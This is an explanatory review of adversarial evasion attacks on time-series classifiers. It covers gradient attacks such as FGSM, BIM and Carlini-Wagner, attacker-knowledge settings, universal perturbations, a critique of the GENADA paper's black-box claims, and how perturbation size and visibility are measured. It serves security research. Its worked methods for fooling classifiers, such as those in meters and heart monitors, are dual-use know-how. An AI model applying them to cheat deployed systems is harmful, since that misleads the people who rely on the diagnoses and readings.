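# Attacking time-series classifiers without knowing the model: access, transfer and how transfer is measured

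## Time-series classifiers and the attacks made on them

A time series is a list of measurements in the order they were taken, such as the voltage of a heartbeat, the movement of a wrist, or the power a house draws from the grid. A time-series classifier is a model that assigns one label to the whole list, such as "healthy" or "arrhythmia". An evasion attack slightly changes the input to a trained model so that the model returns a wrong label. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The best-known attacks require access to the model's parameters and gradients. Someone who wants to cheat an electricity meter or a food-testing device will often have neither, so much of the research is about what an attacker can do without them.

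### Labelled series and the archives

A smartwatch's accelerometer and gyroscope each record motion along three axes, which gives six numbers at every instant. The public dataset BasicMotions contains recordings of this kind, each 100 time points long and labelled as resting, walking, running or playing badminton. A recording with all six channels is a multivariate time series. A single channel is a univariate time series, an ordered list x = (x₁, …, x_T). Developers train a classifier on labelled recordings. Given a new recording, the classifier typically computes a score or probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest value.

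Most of the data for this research comes from two collections. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) started the univariate one in 2002 with 16 datasets and had expanded it to 128 by 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). The University of East Anglia (UEA) released a multivariate counterpart with 30 datasets in 2018. Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues (2026) enlarged it to 133 and renamed it Multiverse in *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning*.

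Several features of the UCR archive affect how to interpret attack results. Each dataset has one fixed division into training and test series, so that others can reproduce results exactly. The curators also z-normalised most series by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a change of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation rather than 0.1 of the original unit, such as a volt. Some datasets are tiny, such as Beef, a set of meat spectra with 30 test series, where a single series changes the accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

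Dau and colleagues also warn that a selective choice of datasets can mislead. They invented a deliberately silly method, which discards the first quarter of every series before comparing it with others, and showed that it beats the ordinary comparison on 20 datasets of their choosing. Over the 85 datasets then in the archive, it did better on 19 and lost or drew on 66. An attack paper that reports four or five datasets deserves suspicion for the same reason.

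### The models an attacker may face

The most important property of a classifier for the attacks below is whether its output changes smoothly with its input. Training uses a loss J(x, y), which grows as the model's probability for the label y shrinks. If the model is smooth, one can compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the input. The gradient consists of T numbers, one per time point, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that measurement increases.

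The traditional benchmark, a nearest-neighbour classifier, has no slope that an attacker can use. It compares the new series with every training series and copies the label of the closest one. Plain Euclidean distance compares points at the same position in each series. Dynamic time warping (DTW) lets a point match one slightly earlier or later and takes the alignment with the smallest total difference, so two people walking at slightly different speeds still come out as similar. With either distance, a tiny change to one measurement almost always leaves the nearest neighbour and the label the same, so the slope is zero. A large enough change makes the label jump, but neither case tells an attacker which direction to change the series in. The DTW distance itself does have slopes, but they change abruptly wherever the best alignment switches.

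Convolutional networks are the models most often attacked in this literature. They slide short filters along the series and learn which local shapes distinguish the labels. The fully convolutional network (FCN) stacks three layers of such filters, averages the result over time and passes the averages to a final layer that produces probabilities. The residual network (ResNet) is deeper. The version attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019) has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with filters 8, 5 and 3 points long, and shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Both networks are differentiable from end to end.

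Recurrent networks process a series one time point at a time and carry an internal state forward. Attention models, or transformers, compute how strongly each part of the series should influence each other part. Gradients can be computed for both. Researchers now favor transformers over recurrent networks. Of the 54 new multivariate methods that Middlehurst and colleagues counted in peer-reviewed papers from 2025, 16 were transformers and one was recurrent.

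Another large group of methods computes features first and then classifies them. ROCKET applies thousands of random filters, records the maximum response and the proportion of positive responses for each, and fits a linear model to these features. The proportion is calculated from a count, so it changes in jumps. Other methods measure the distance to fragments of series that help distinguish the classes (shapelets), summarise random intervals, or turn the series into "words" and count them. HIVE-COTE 2.0 is an ensemble of four such components. Several of these methods rely on decision trees or counts, so an attacker cannot simply differentiate through them.

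These models still matter to an attacker. *Bake off redux* (Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall, 2023) reports a mean accuracy on 112 UCR datasets of 0.756 for nearest neighbour with DTW and 0.884 for MultiROCKET-Hydra, a descendant of ROCKET. In the 2026 Multiverse comparison, HIVE-COTE 2.0 had the best average rank of 17 classifiers, although several others were not significantly worse. So a careful engineer might not choose the networks that are easiest to attack with gradients.

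### What makes an example adversarial

Write C(x) for the label a classifier assigns to x, and y for the label it ought to assign. There are two ways of asking for an adversarial example x′, and papers do not always keep them apart. One asks for the smallest change that succeeds:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to C(x′) ≠ y.

The other fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance and asks for as much damage as it allows:

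maximise J(x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Both problems are untargeted, since any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label t. The first problem then requires C(x′) = t, and the second minimises J(x′, t). The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, as in 67 of the 133 Multiverse datasets. With many labels the difference is considerable, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports targeted attacks for the easiest wrong label, a random one and the hardest.

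The bars ‖·‖ stand for a norm, a way of boiling the whole change down to one number. Image research settled on three, and time-series research took them over:

- ℓ0 counts how many points differ.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change at any single point.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms behave differently as series get longer. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every point by up to 0.1, so the ℓ2 norm of the change can reach 0.1·√T for a series of T points. That is about 0.49 for 24 points and 2.24 for 500.

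Papers differ in what they call an "adversarial" example. A model mislabels some inputs before they are changed, so the smallest successful change to them is zero. Carlini and Wagner point out that if the attacker may choose the easiest wrong label, an attack on a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy succeeds on a fifth of inputs without changing them. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compute their attacks without the true labels, and their formal definition requires the model's own prediction to change. An attack may also fail when the size of the change is limited. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) acknowledge this in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, but still call every image their methods produce "adversarial". A count of "adversarial examples" can therefore mean successful attacks or all attempts.

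### One step: the fast gradient sign method

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who may move every value by at most ε changes the score most by moving each one by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n input values and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n, so many small changes can add up to a large effect.

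Their guess was that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient standing in for the weights. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of the slope, +1 or −1, and discards its size. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and the plus with a minus, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes. The attacker needs to compute only one gradient per input.

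Suppose a toy classifier takes a five-point series and computes the score z = w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ − 0.2. It labels the series "walking" if z is positive and "resting" otherwise, and its probability of walking is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The series below is z-normalised, its correct label is "walking", and the budget is ε = 0.1.

| Time point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series x | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
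| Weight w | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient of the loss | −0.43 | 0.21 | −0.21 | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| FGSM step | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Altered series x′ | −1.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

The original score is −1.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 1.5 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.574 for walking. The step lowers the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The new score is −0.1, so the probability of walking falls to 0.475 and the answer changes to "resting".

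Points 2 and 3 have half the slope of the others but move just as far. A step of 0.075 would have brought the score to zero, and any larger step would have changed the label. FGSM takes the full 0.1 because its formula doesn't include a check for whether the label has changed. The method is exact for a linear classifier like this one, meaning that no other change within the same ℓ∞ budget does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

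### Many small steps

A neural network is not linear, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens 0.1 further on. Kurakin and colleagues therefore take several small steps of size α and compute the gradient afresh each time:

x′ ← clip(x′ + α · sign(∇J(x′, y))).

Here "clip" moves any point that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. This loop is the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers call iFGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is closely related but usually starts from a random position within ε of the original series. Authors use these names loosely.

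On the toy series, with α = 0.02, the score goes from 0.30 to 0.22, 0.14, 0.06, −0.02 and −0.10. The label changes at the fourth step, but BIM still takes the fifth. It ends exactly where FGSM did because the slopes of a linear model never change sign. In a real network, some slopes change sign along the way, so some points finish short of the limit. BIM is still designed to do the most damage within the budget, and Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps so that the image could reach the edge of that budget.

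### Looking for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner went back to the other problem, the one that minimises the change. The condition C(x′) = t is awkward for an optimiser since it is either true or false. They replaced it with a quantity that shrinks gradually, and for the ℓ2 norm their attack amounts to

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

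The Z values are the network's raw scores for each label, before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, f is positive while some other label scores higher than t, and zero otherwise. Once f is zero, only the first term remains, and minimising it moves the series back towards the original. The search therefore settles close to the boundary between the labels. With a positive κ, f keeps falling until t's score leads by κ, so an attacker can get a more confident mistake by accepting a larger change to the series.

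The size of the change depends on the constant c and the choice of f. If c is too small, the optimiser hardly leaves the starting point, and if it is too large, the optimiser crosses the boundary without keeping the distance small. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of binary search to find the smallest c that works. Each round has 10,000 optimisation steps, for a total of 200,000, compared with one for FGSM. They also tested seven candidates for f. The best gave changes about a third the size of those from the worst, the cross-entropy loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. Their paper also discusses how to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, but this is mostly unnecessary for a z-normalised series because it has no fixed limits.

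For the toy classifier, we can directly calculate the smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary. It is (−0.086, 0.043, −0.043, −0.086, 0.086), which is proportional to the weights, and its length is 0.160, against 0.224 for the FGSM change. Points with larger weights, ignoring sign, move more than points with smaller ones. The largest single move, 0.086, is bigger than the uniform 0.075 that would also have reached the boundary, so which change is smallest depends on the norm.

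These attacks produce two kinds of adversarial example. FGSM and BIM use up a given perturbation budget, often moving the input well past the decision boundary, and the result to report is how many inputs fool the model. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds on nearly every input in the white-box setting (all the test images, in the original experiments), but the size of the change varies. With κ = 0, its examples lie only just across the boundary. They fool the model that supplied the gradients, but a second model with a slightly different boundary may well classify them correctly. Comparing the success rates of the two kinds of attack makes little sense without also comparing the sizes of their changes.

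### From images to time series

All of these methods came from image recognition, and for several years almost nobody tried them on time series. The only earlier attempt Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found was a 2018 paper by Oregi and colleagues, who attacked a nearest-neighbour classifier that used DTW. This classifier has no gradient, so they used a "soft" version of the neighbour rule, which they tested on a single simulated dataset.

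In 2019 Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and BIM against ResNet on all 85 datasets of the older UCR archive, with ε = 0.1. Accuracy fell by an average of 43.2 per cent under FGSM and 56.89 per cent under BIM. These figures seem to be percentage points, because the falls on Beef were 56.7 and 66.7, which correspond to 17 and 20 of its 30 test series. On FordA, where the classifier diagnoses a fault from 500 measurements of engine noise, BIM cut accuracy almost to zero at larger values of ε, while FGSM, which takes a single large step, no longer worked well.

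Shorter series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, with 24 points per series, was the second hardest dataset to attack and needed an ε of at least 0.3. The linear argument predicts this, since the shift in the score grows with the number of points the attacker can change. Simulated datasets were also hard to attack, but the explanation is more speculative. Their classes were designed to look different to people, so small changes may not be enough to blur the differences.

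The team chose ε = 0.1 "heuristically", by analogy with the image papers. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is a tenth of the range from black to white, but on a z-normalised series it is a tenth of a standard deviation. The value also doesn't indicate much about what a person would notice in a plotted curve. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification* that FGSM noise tends to look like a square wave when plotted. The gradients in the 2019 experiments all came from ResNet itself, although the team also tried the altered series on an FCN.

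## What an attacker may know, and what "model-agnostic" means

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues had ResNet on their own machines, so they could compute any gradient. Someone trying to fool a utility's meter has much less access. Papers differ in how much access they assume, but authors tend to call all of these cases "black-box".

### Eight things to know about a target

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, divide an attacker's knowledge of a classifier into four parts: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. They put a hat on any part the attacker lacks and has to replace. If an attacker knows the target is an FCN but has to collect new recordings and train a copy on them, the attacker's knowledge is written (D̂, X, f, ŵ).

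Attacks on time series need a longer list, because it also matters what the target returns when someone sends it an input (a query):

- Architecture: the kind of model, such as an FCN or a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW.
- Parameters: the trained weights.
- Training data: the series and labels the model learned from.
- Input preprocessing: any filtering, resampling or z-normalising before the series reaches the model.
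- Class list: the labels the model can return.
- Output scores: a number for each class, or for the few leading ones.
- Output label: the winning class and nothing else.
- Number of queries: how many inputs the attacker may send.

Preprocessing is easy to overlook, but it can undo an attack. The toy classifier labelled the series −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0 "walking" with a score of 0.3. Moving every point by 0.076 in the FGSM direction lowers the score to −0.004, just enough to change the label. But if the deployed system z-normalises its input, it shifts and stretches the altered series slightly, because that series has a mean of −0.015 and a standard deviation of 0.987. The score is then 0.014, and the label is still "walking". If the attacker had added the same constant to every point, z-normalising would have removed the change completely.

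Biggio and Roli describe a similar failure in malware detection, where adding code that never runs doesn't affect a detector that watches the program run. They use it to argue that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows something. The attacker at least knows what the classifier is for, and so has some idea of what data its developers used and which changes could matter. For a heart monitor, knowing the purpose is usually enough to work out the classes too. For an image classifier, it isn't always enough. When Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked Google's Cloud Vision service in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the service chose among several thousand unpublished labels.

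Papers formalise the last item as a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (2020) defines this as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack on that input counts as a failure. The limit may come from a rate cap, the price of queries or the attacker's wish not to attract attention. There may also be no limit. *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that runs inside an encrypted enclave on the attacker's own hardware, where the attacker can send any number of queries but cannot see the parameters.

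### From white-box to no contact

In the white-box setting the attacker has everything on the list. In the next three settings the attacker has no access to the internals but can still query the system, which returns all the scores in the first, only the top scores in the second, and only the label in the third. The attacker doesn't need to know the preprocessing in these three settings, because the deployed system applies it to every query.

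Ilyas and colleagues measured how much harder it is to attack an ImageNet classifier when the attacker sees less of its output. Their attacks were targeted, with ε = 0.05 and a random wrong label as the target. With all the scores, they succeeded on 99.2 per cent of images, using a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, they succeeded on 93.6 per cent, with a median of 49,624 queries. With the label alone, they succeeded on 90 per cent, with a median of about 2.7 million. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that one commercial image service charged, an attack would cost about $28 per image with all the scores and about $6,500 with the label alone. A series of 150 points has far fewer values to search over than an image, so attacks on time series should need fewer queries, but there is no obvious reason for the order of the three settings to change.

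An attacker can always ignore extra information, so a richer answer from the model should never make an attack worse. In practice, published attacks that use more information sometimes do worse. Among 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya and colleagues found only one designed for the top-scores setting. They built a much better one, but it still usually did worse than an attack that uses only the label. The settings are therefore ordered by how much information the attacker has, which a particular method may not use well.

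Other attackers get no answers at all. Someone writing malware, for example, may have no way to query the victim's scanner before releasing it. What matters then is how well the attacker can imitate the target at home, and three cases are worth separating:

- Same recipe: the attacker knows the architecture, the preprocessing and how the developers trained the model, and has the training data or fresh data from the same source.
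- Same data: the attacker has the training data but doesn't know the architecture.
- Own data: the attacker knows neither and has only recordings of a similar kind.

Even in the first case, a copy won't have the target's exact weights, because training starts from random values. A downloaded model can be harder to classify. If its makers trained it on data like the target's, the attacker benefits from those data without having them. Suya and colleagues count this as knowledge of the data. They also warn that such ready-made models are less common outside image recognition.

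These seven settings can't all be ranked from least to most access, because an attacker who gets labels but has no data and one who has all the data but gets no labels each have something the other lacks. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026) avoids this problem by rating knowledge of the model and knowledge of the data separately. Its "no access" category also includes attackers who can't send queries but can see the outputs for some inputs, which would fit a patient who sees the diagnoses from their own heart monitor.

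### What papers mean by "black-box"

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, define a black-box attack in their introduction as one with access only to the target's training procedure and architecture, which is the same-recipe setting. They took the definition from Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Tramèr and colleagues were testing defences that developers build in during training, and wanted to assume that the attacker knows about the defence. In their formal definition, the attacker may draw fresh samples from the same source as the training data. In their experiments, they used the target's own training data, but always with a local model of a different architecture.

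The introduction's definition makes sense for that purpose, but it doesn't describe the attack Karim and colleagues went on to use. In their methods section, they rule out access to the model's internals and training data, and allow only the predicted label. The attack sends the target a set of unlabelled series once and trains a surrogate on the labels that come back. This is the label-only setting with a small query budget.

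*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) allows the attacker "only model predictions", which appears to mean scores. Its attack, BlackTreeS, slightly changes parts of a series and measures how much the loss changes, whereas a label alone would usually stay the same after a small change. This attacker therefore gets scores but knows nothing about the recipe. Karim and colleagues' introduction describes the opposite case, an attacker who knows the recipe but gets no scores. Because the two attackers have almost no knowledge in common, we would learn little about either attack by comparing their "black-box" success rates.

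Papers use "grey-box" to mean different things. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), a grey-box attacker has data similar to the training data and builds a surrogate, while a black-box attacker has no such data and relies on queries. In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), the grey-box attacker is the one with query access. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses the term for an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters, or who has similar training data. Readers therefore need to check what each paper allowed the attacker to use.

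### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

An attack can be model-agnostic in three ways. Its method may apply to any classifier, although the attacker has to run it again for each one. A single example it produces may fool several classifiers. Or the attacker may not know the target's architecture. Any of these can be true without the others.

Suppose a developer wants to test her own HIVE-COTE 2.0 ensemble. She knows everything about it but can't differentiate through its trees and counts. She can still run the Boundary Attack, which, as *ReLATE+* (2025) explains, starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and shrinks the perturbation while keeping the label wrong. The attack needs no gradients, so it is model-agnostic even though she has full knowledge of the model. Its examples end up close to her model's decision boundary, so, like Carlini and Wagner's with κ = 0, they may not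 fool another model. For example, if the constant in the toy classifier's formula were −0.1 instead of −0.2, the altered series would score 0.096 instead of −0.004 and count as "walking" again.

The altered series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed on ResNet are the opposite case. Some of them also fooled a different architecture, but the method that produced them needed ResNet's gradients. It would not have worked on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which provides no usable gradients. The experimenters also knew exactly which networks they were attacking.

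An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture won't necessarily produce examples that fool several models, or use a method that works on every model. In a pilot experiment on the UWave dataset, Ding and colleagues trained a substitute on the target's predictions and attacked that instead. The attack succeeded only 2.3 per cent of the time, which they attributed to the large differences between time-series classifiers. Another common method estimates the gradient from small changes in the scores, but Suya and colleagues point out that this makes no sense if the target turns out not to be differentiable.

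### Universal perturbations: one change, many inputs

A universal perturbation is sometimes lumped in with all this, but it concerns inputs and not models. It is a single change v that the attacker can add to almost any input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require two things of it:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ξ is the perturbation budget and 1 − δ is the share of inputs whose label should change. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. If the current v doesn't yet fool an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that takes this image across the boundary, adds it to v and trims the result back to the budget. It makes several passes, until v fools enough of the set.

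The toy classifier has a limited universal perturbation. Because the classifier is linear, the FGSM step is the same for every "walking" series and always lowers the score by 0.4, so it fools the classifier on every "walking" series with a score below 0.4. On a "resting" series, it only moves the score further from the boundary. One fixed change can't push both classes across a flat boundary, so a perturbation that works on all classes depends on the more complicated boundaries of a neural network.

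Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, looked for universal perturbations on 54 UCR datasets, with ResNet as the target and ε = 0.1. Results varied widely. On FISH, one perturbation cut accuracy from 97.7 to 13.1 per cent, almost as far as FGSM did with a separate change for each series (12.6). On Plane, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. On Trace, the universal perturbation left accuracy at 34 per cent, while BIM, which perturbs each series separately, left it at 52. BIM could have used the universal change on every series, so it must have missed much more damaging changes within the same budget, and its results don't show the worst an attacker could do.

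All of this was white-box work on a single network. The definition does not require v to fool a second network, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished between fooling one network on many inputs and fooling other networks too. They tested both on six image networks. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 changed 77.8 per cent of that network's labels and between 53.6 and 73.5 per cent on the other five. The one computed for GoogLeNet changed 78.9 per cent of GoogLeNet's labels but only 39.2 to 46.2 per cent on the others. They describe such perturbations as, to some extent, "doubly universal", and the lower rates on other networks are a good reason to keep that qualifier.

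An attacker may not know when a time-series recording starts, a problem that doesn't arise with photographs. A perturbation that works only from the first time point is of little use on a continuous signal. *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (2022) presents a perturbation that works regardless of timing, tested on speech and on unintended radiated emissions, the electromagnetic noise that devices give off.

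### GENADA: white-box preparation for a "black-box" attack

A recent attack on time series shows why these distinctions matter. In August 2026, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, in *GENADA*, proposed to replace the repeated gradient calculations of iterative FGSM (iFGSM, the same loop as BIM) with a second neural network. This generator G reads a series and produces a change for every time point:

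δ = ε · tanh(G(x)).

The tanh function keeps each value between −1 and 1, so no point can move by more than ε. The target classifier stays frozen during training. The training procedure adds δ to the series, passes the result through the target, computes the loss for the opposite label (all the datasets have two classes) and backpropagates it through the target to adjust G. Once G is trained, a single forward pass gives the change for a new series. In this pass, a sign function replaces tanh, so every point moves by the full ε. A variant, iGENADA, splits the change into several smaller steps and feeds the altered series back to G after each one.

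The problem statement describes a black-box scenario in which the attacker has no access to the target or its weights. That can't be true of the whole attack, because part of it requires backpropagating through the target. A later section of the same paper acknowledges that the generator needs white-box access. The attacker doesn't need the target's gradients at the moment of attack, which makes the attack faster but doesn't make it black-box.

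Baronov and colleagues also describe a distilled version. It runs iFGSM once on the training series, stores the resulting perturbations and trains the generator to reproduce them. The attacker needs the target's gradients to compute the perturbations, but not to train the generator afterwards. The paper suggests that a black-box attack could supply the perturbations instead, which would remove the need for gradients altogether, but the distillation method it describes uses iFGSM.

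The experiments used three UCR datasets: PowerCons (144 points per series, 180 test series), GunPoint (150 points, 150 test series) and Strawberry (235 points, 370 test series). The targets were a recurrent network (LSTM), a convolutional network (ResCNN) and a transformer (PatchTST), with ε between 0.3 and 0.4. The fooling rate is the share of all test series whose predicted label changes.

| Dataset | Target | iFGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
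|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint | ResCNN | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

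On average iFGSM reaches 0.80, GENADA 0.71 and iGENADA 0.74. The better of the two generators beats iFGSM in three of the nine cases, and only one of those wins is large. That win, against the LSTM on PowerCons, looks like a failure of the baseline, because iFGSM reached only 0.113 there while single-step FGSM reached 0.361. Each generator figure is also the best over several generator architectures, which inflates the generators' results if the choice was made on the test series. The paper's summary, "comparable attack quality", seems a little generous, although a faster attack might well be worth the loss in quality.

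The paper also reports that the generators "remain effective" when their architecture differs from the target's, and takes this as support for black-box use. But the attacker chooses the generator, so fooling an LSTM with a transformer generator trained against that same LSTM shows only that the attacker has some freedom in choosing the generator's architecture. To test whether the attack works on a target the generator never trained against, one could train the generator against the LSTM and try its altered series on PatchTST. GENADA also can't be used on every classifier, because its training needs a differentiable target.

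### The settings side by side

The table lists what the attacker has in each setting. It omits the class list because attackers usually know it, except with services like Cloud Vision. "Not needed" means that the attacker doesn't need to know the preprocessing, because the queried system applies it to each input.

| Setting | Architecture | Parameters | Training data | Preprocessing | What the target returns | Example |
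|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | yes | yes | yes | yes | everything, including gradients | FGSM, BIM, training a GENADA generator |
| All scores | no | no | no | not needed | a score for every class, up to the query budget | BlackTreeS |
| Top scores | no | no | no | not needed | scores for the leading classes, up to the query budget | the attack on Cloud Vision |
| Label only | no | no | no | not needed | one label per query, up to the query budget | the experiments of Karim and colleagues |
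| Same recipe | yes | no | yes, or fresh data from the same source | yes | nothing | the definition of Tramèr and colleagues |
| Same data | no | no | yes | usually | nothing | series altered on ResNet and tried on an FCN |
| Own data | no | no | no, only similar recordings | no | nothing | a malware writer who can't reach the victim's scanner |

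## What counts as a small change to a time series

A perturbation budget must preserve the correct label and keep people, or software that checks the data, from noticing the change. The first requirement matters because if an attacker turns a healthy heartbeat into a real arrhythmia, a classifier that answers "arrhythmia" is correct. A small ℓ∞ limit meets both requirements fairly well on photographs but can fail either on time series.

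### Why a plot hides less than a photograph

Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, changed one pixel of a photograph and one point of a heartbeat series by 37.72 per cent each. The changed pixel is hard to find, but the changed point stands out as a spike. This is partly because a photograph at the usual input size for their image network has 50,176 pixels, while a series in their heartbeat dataset, ECG200, has only 96 points. Gu and colleagues liken changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of pixels.

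Small changes at every point can also be visible. FGSM noise, for example, looks like a square wave, and Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe it as a sawtooth in *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification*. The changes are easier to see in short series, because attacks on them tend to need a larger ε.

Whether people notice a change also depends on how the data is drawn. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) displays voltages from three places on a power grid as an image, with one row per place and 680 samples across. FGSM noise is barely visible in it, whereas the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which typically changes fewer points by more, leaves obvious marks. An engineer looking at the same voltages as curves might well have spotted both.

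A change with a large norm can also be hard to see. Suppose a series of 100 points is flat except for one spike 5 units high. Moving the spike one time point later changes two points by 5 each, so the ℓ2 norm of the change is √50, or about 7.1. FGSM with ε = 0.1 roughens the whole series by changing each point by 0.1, and the ℓ2 norm of that change is only 1.0. Most people looking at a plot would notice the roughness but miss the shifted spike.

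### The same ε on two datasets

In the *TSFool* experiments, FGSM ran with ε = 0.3 on ten UCR datasets. To compare the size of the change with the spread of the data, Wang and colleagues calculated

ρ* = ‖δ‖ / Σᵢ (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where δ is the change, and maxᵢ and minᵢ are the highest and lowest values that any series in the dataset takes at time point i. On CBF, a simulated dataset with three shapes, ρ* was 8.24 per cent. On PPOAG, which contains outlines of finger bones labelled by age group, it was 71.52 per cent. Since FGSM moves every point by 0.3, the average range must be about 0.3/0.0824 = 3.6 on CBF and 0.3/0.7152 = 0.42 on PPOAG.

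Z-normalising doesn't make the same ε an equally small change on every dataset. It gives each bone outline in PPOAG a standard deviation of 1 along its own length, but finger bones all have much the same shape, so the outlines hardly differ at any one point. ε would have to be about 0.035 on PPOAG to cover the same share of the range as it does on CBF. FGSM's 87 per cent success rate on PPOAG is therefore not very impressive, because the altered outlines may no longer look like finger bones.

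If the developer z-normalises each series separately, the same ε can allow changes of very different sizes in physical units. For example, if a household's power readings have a standard deviation of 20 watts on a quiet night and 900 watts on an evening of cooking, ε = 0.1 allows a change of 2 watts in the first series and 90 watts in the second. Dividing by the range, as ρ* does, makes datasets easier to compare, but a single extreme reading widens the range and makes every change look smaller.

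### Smooth changes or jagged ones

If the sawtooth gives an attack away, the obvious remedy is to forbid it. The smooth gradient method (SGM) adds a penalty to the attack's objective, known as a fused lasso:

λ · Σₜ |δₜ − δₜ₊₁|.

The penalty grows whenever neighbouring points move by different amounts. In the five-point toy series, the FGSM step was −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1, so the absolute differences between neighbours sum to 0.6. Raising all five points by 0.1 would give zero. The measure's weakness is that a smooth change can be as large as the attacker likes unless something else limits it. A smooth change can also alter the signal's meaning. In a heart trace, a smooth rise in the segment after the main spike is a recognised sign of a heart attack.

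In tests by Gu and colleagues, SGM succeeded about as often as older attacks, but its changes weren't reliably smaller. On the gesture dataset UWave, SGM's changes were larger in ℓ2 than every other attack's for all three classifiers.

Gu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that people notice slow changes, such as a shift in level, and mistake rapid oscillation for noise. Their attack, SFAttack, first finds a shapelet for each class, the fragment of series that best separates it from the others. It puts most of the change there and gives the rest of the series a tenth of the weight. It then uses a discrete cosine transform to split the change into waves of different frequencies, deletes the slowest quarter and rescales the rest to the same ℓ2 norm. It repeats this process for ten steps. SFAttack also aims for the most similar wrong class, which should be easier to reach.

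With white-box access to three classifiers on three datasets, SFAttack succeeded on about 83 per cent of series, compared with 81 per cent for PGD. Gu and colleagues put the reduction in ℓ2 at about 17.4 per cent. There are several reasons for caution:

- The shapelets are half as long as the series, so the changes are not especially local.
- One of the three measures of visibility is the amount of low-frequency change, which SFAttack deletes by design.
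- The stated ℓ2 budget is 0.25, but the reported ℓ2 values for SFAttack run from 4.59 to 15.31, so the two must be on different scales.
- Nobody showed the altered series to people.

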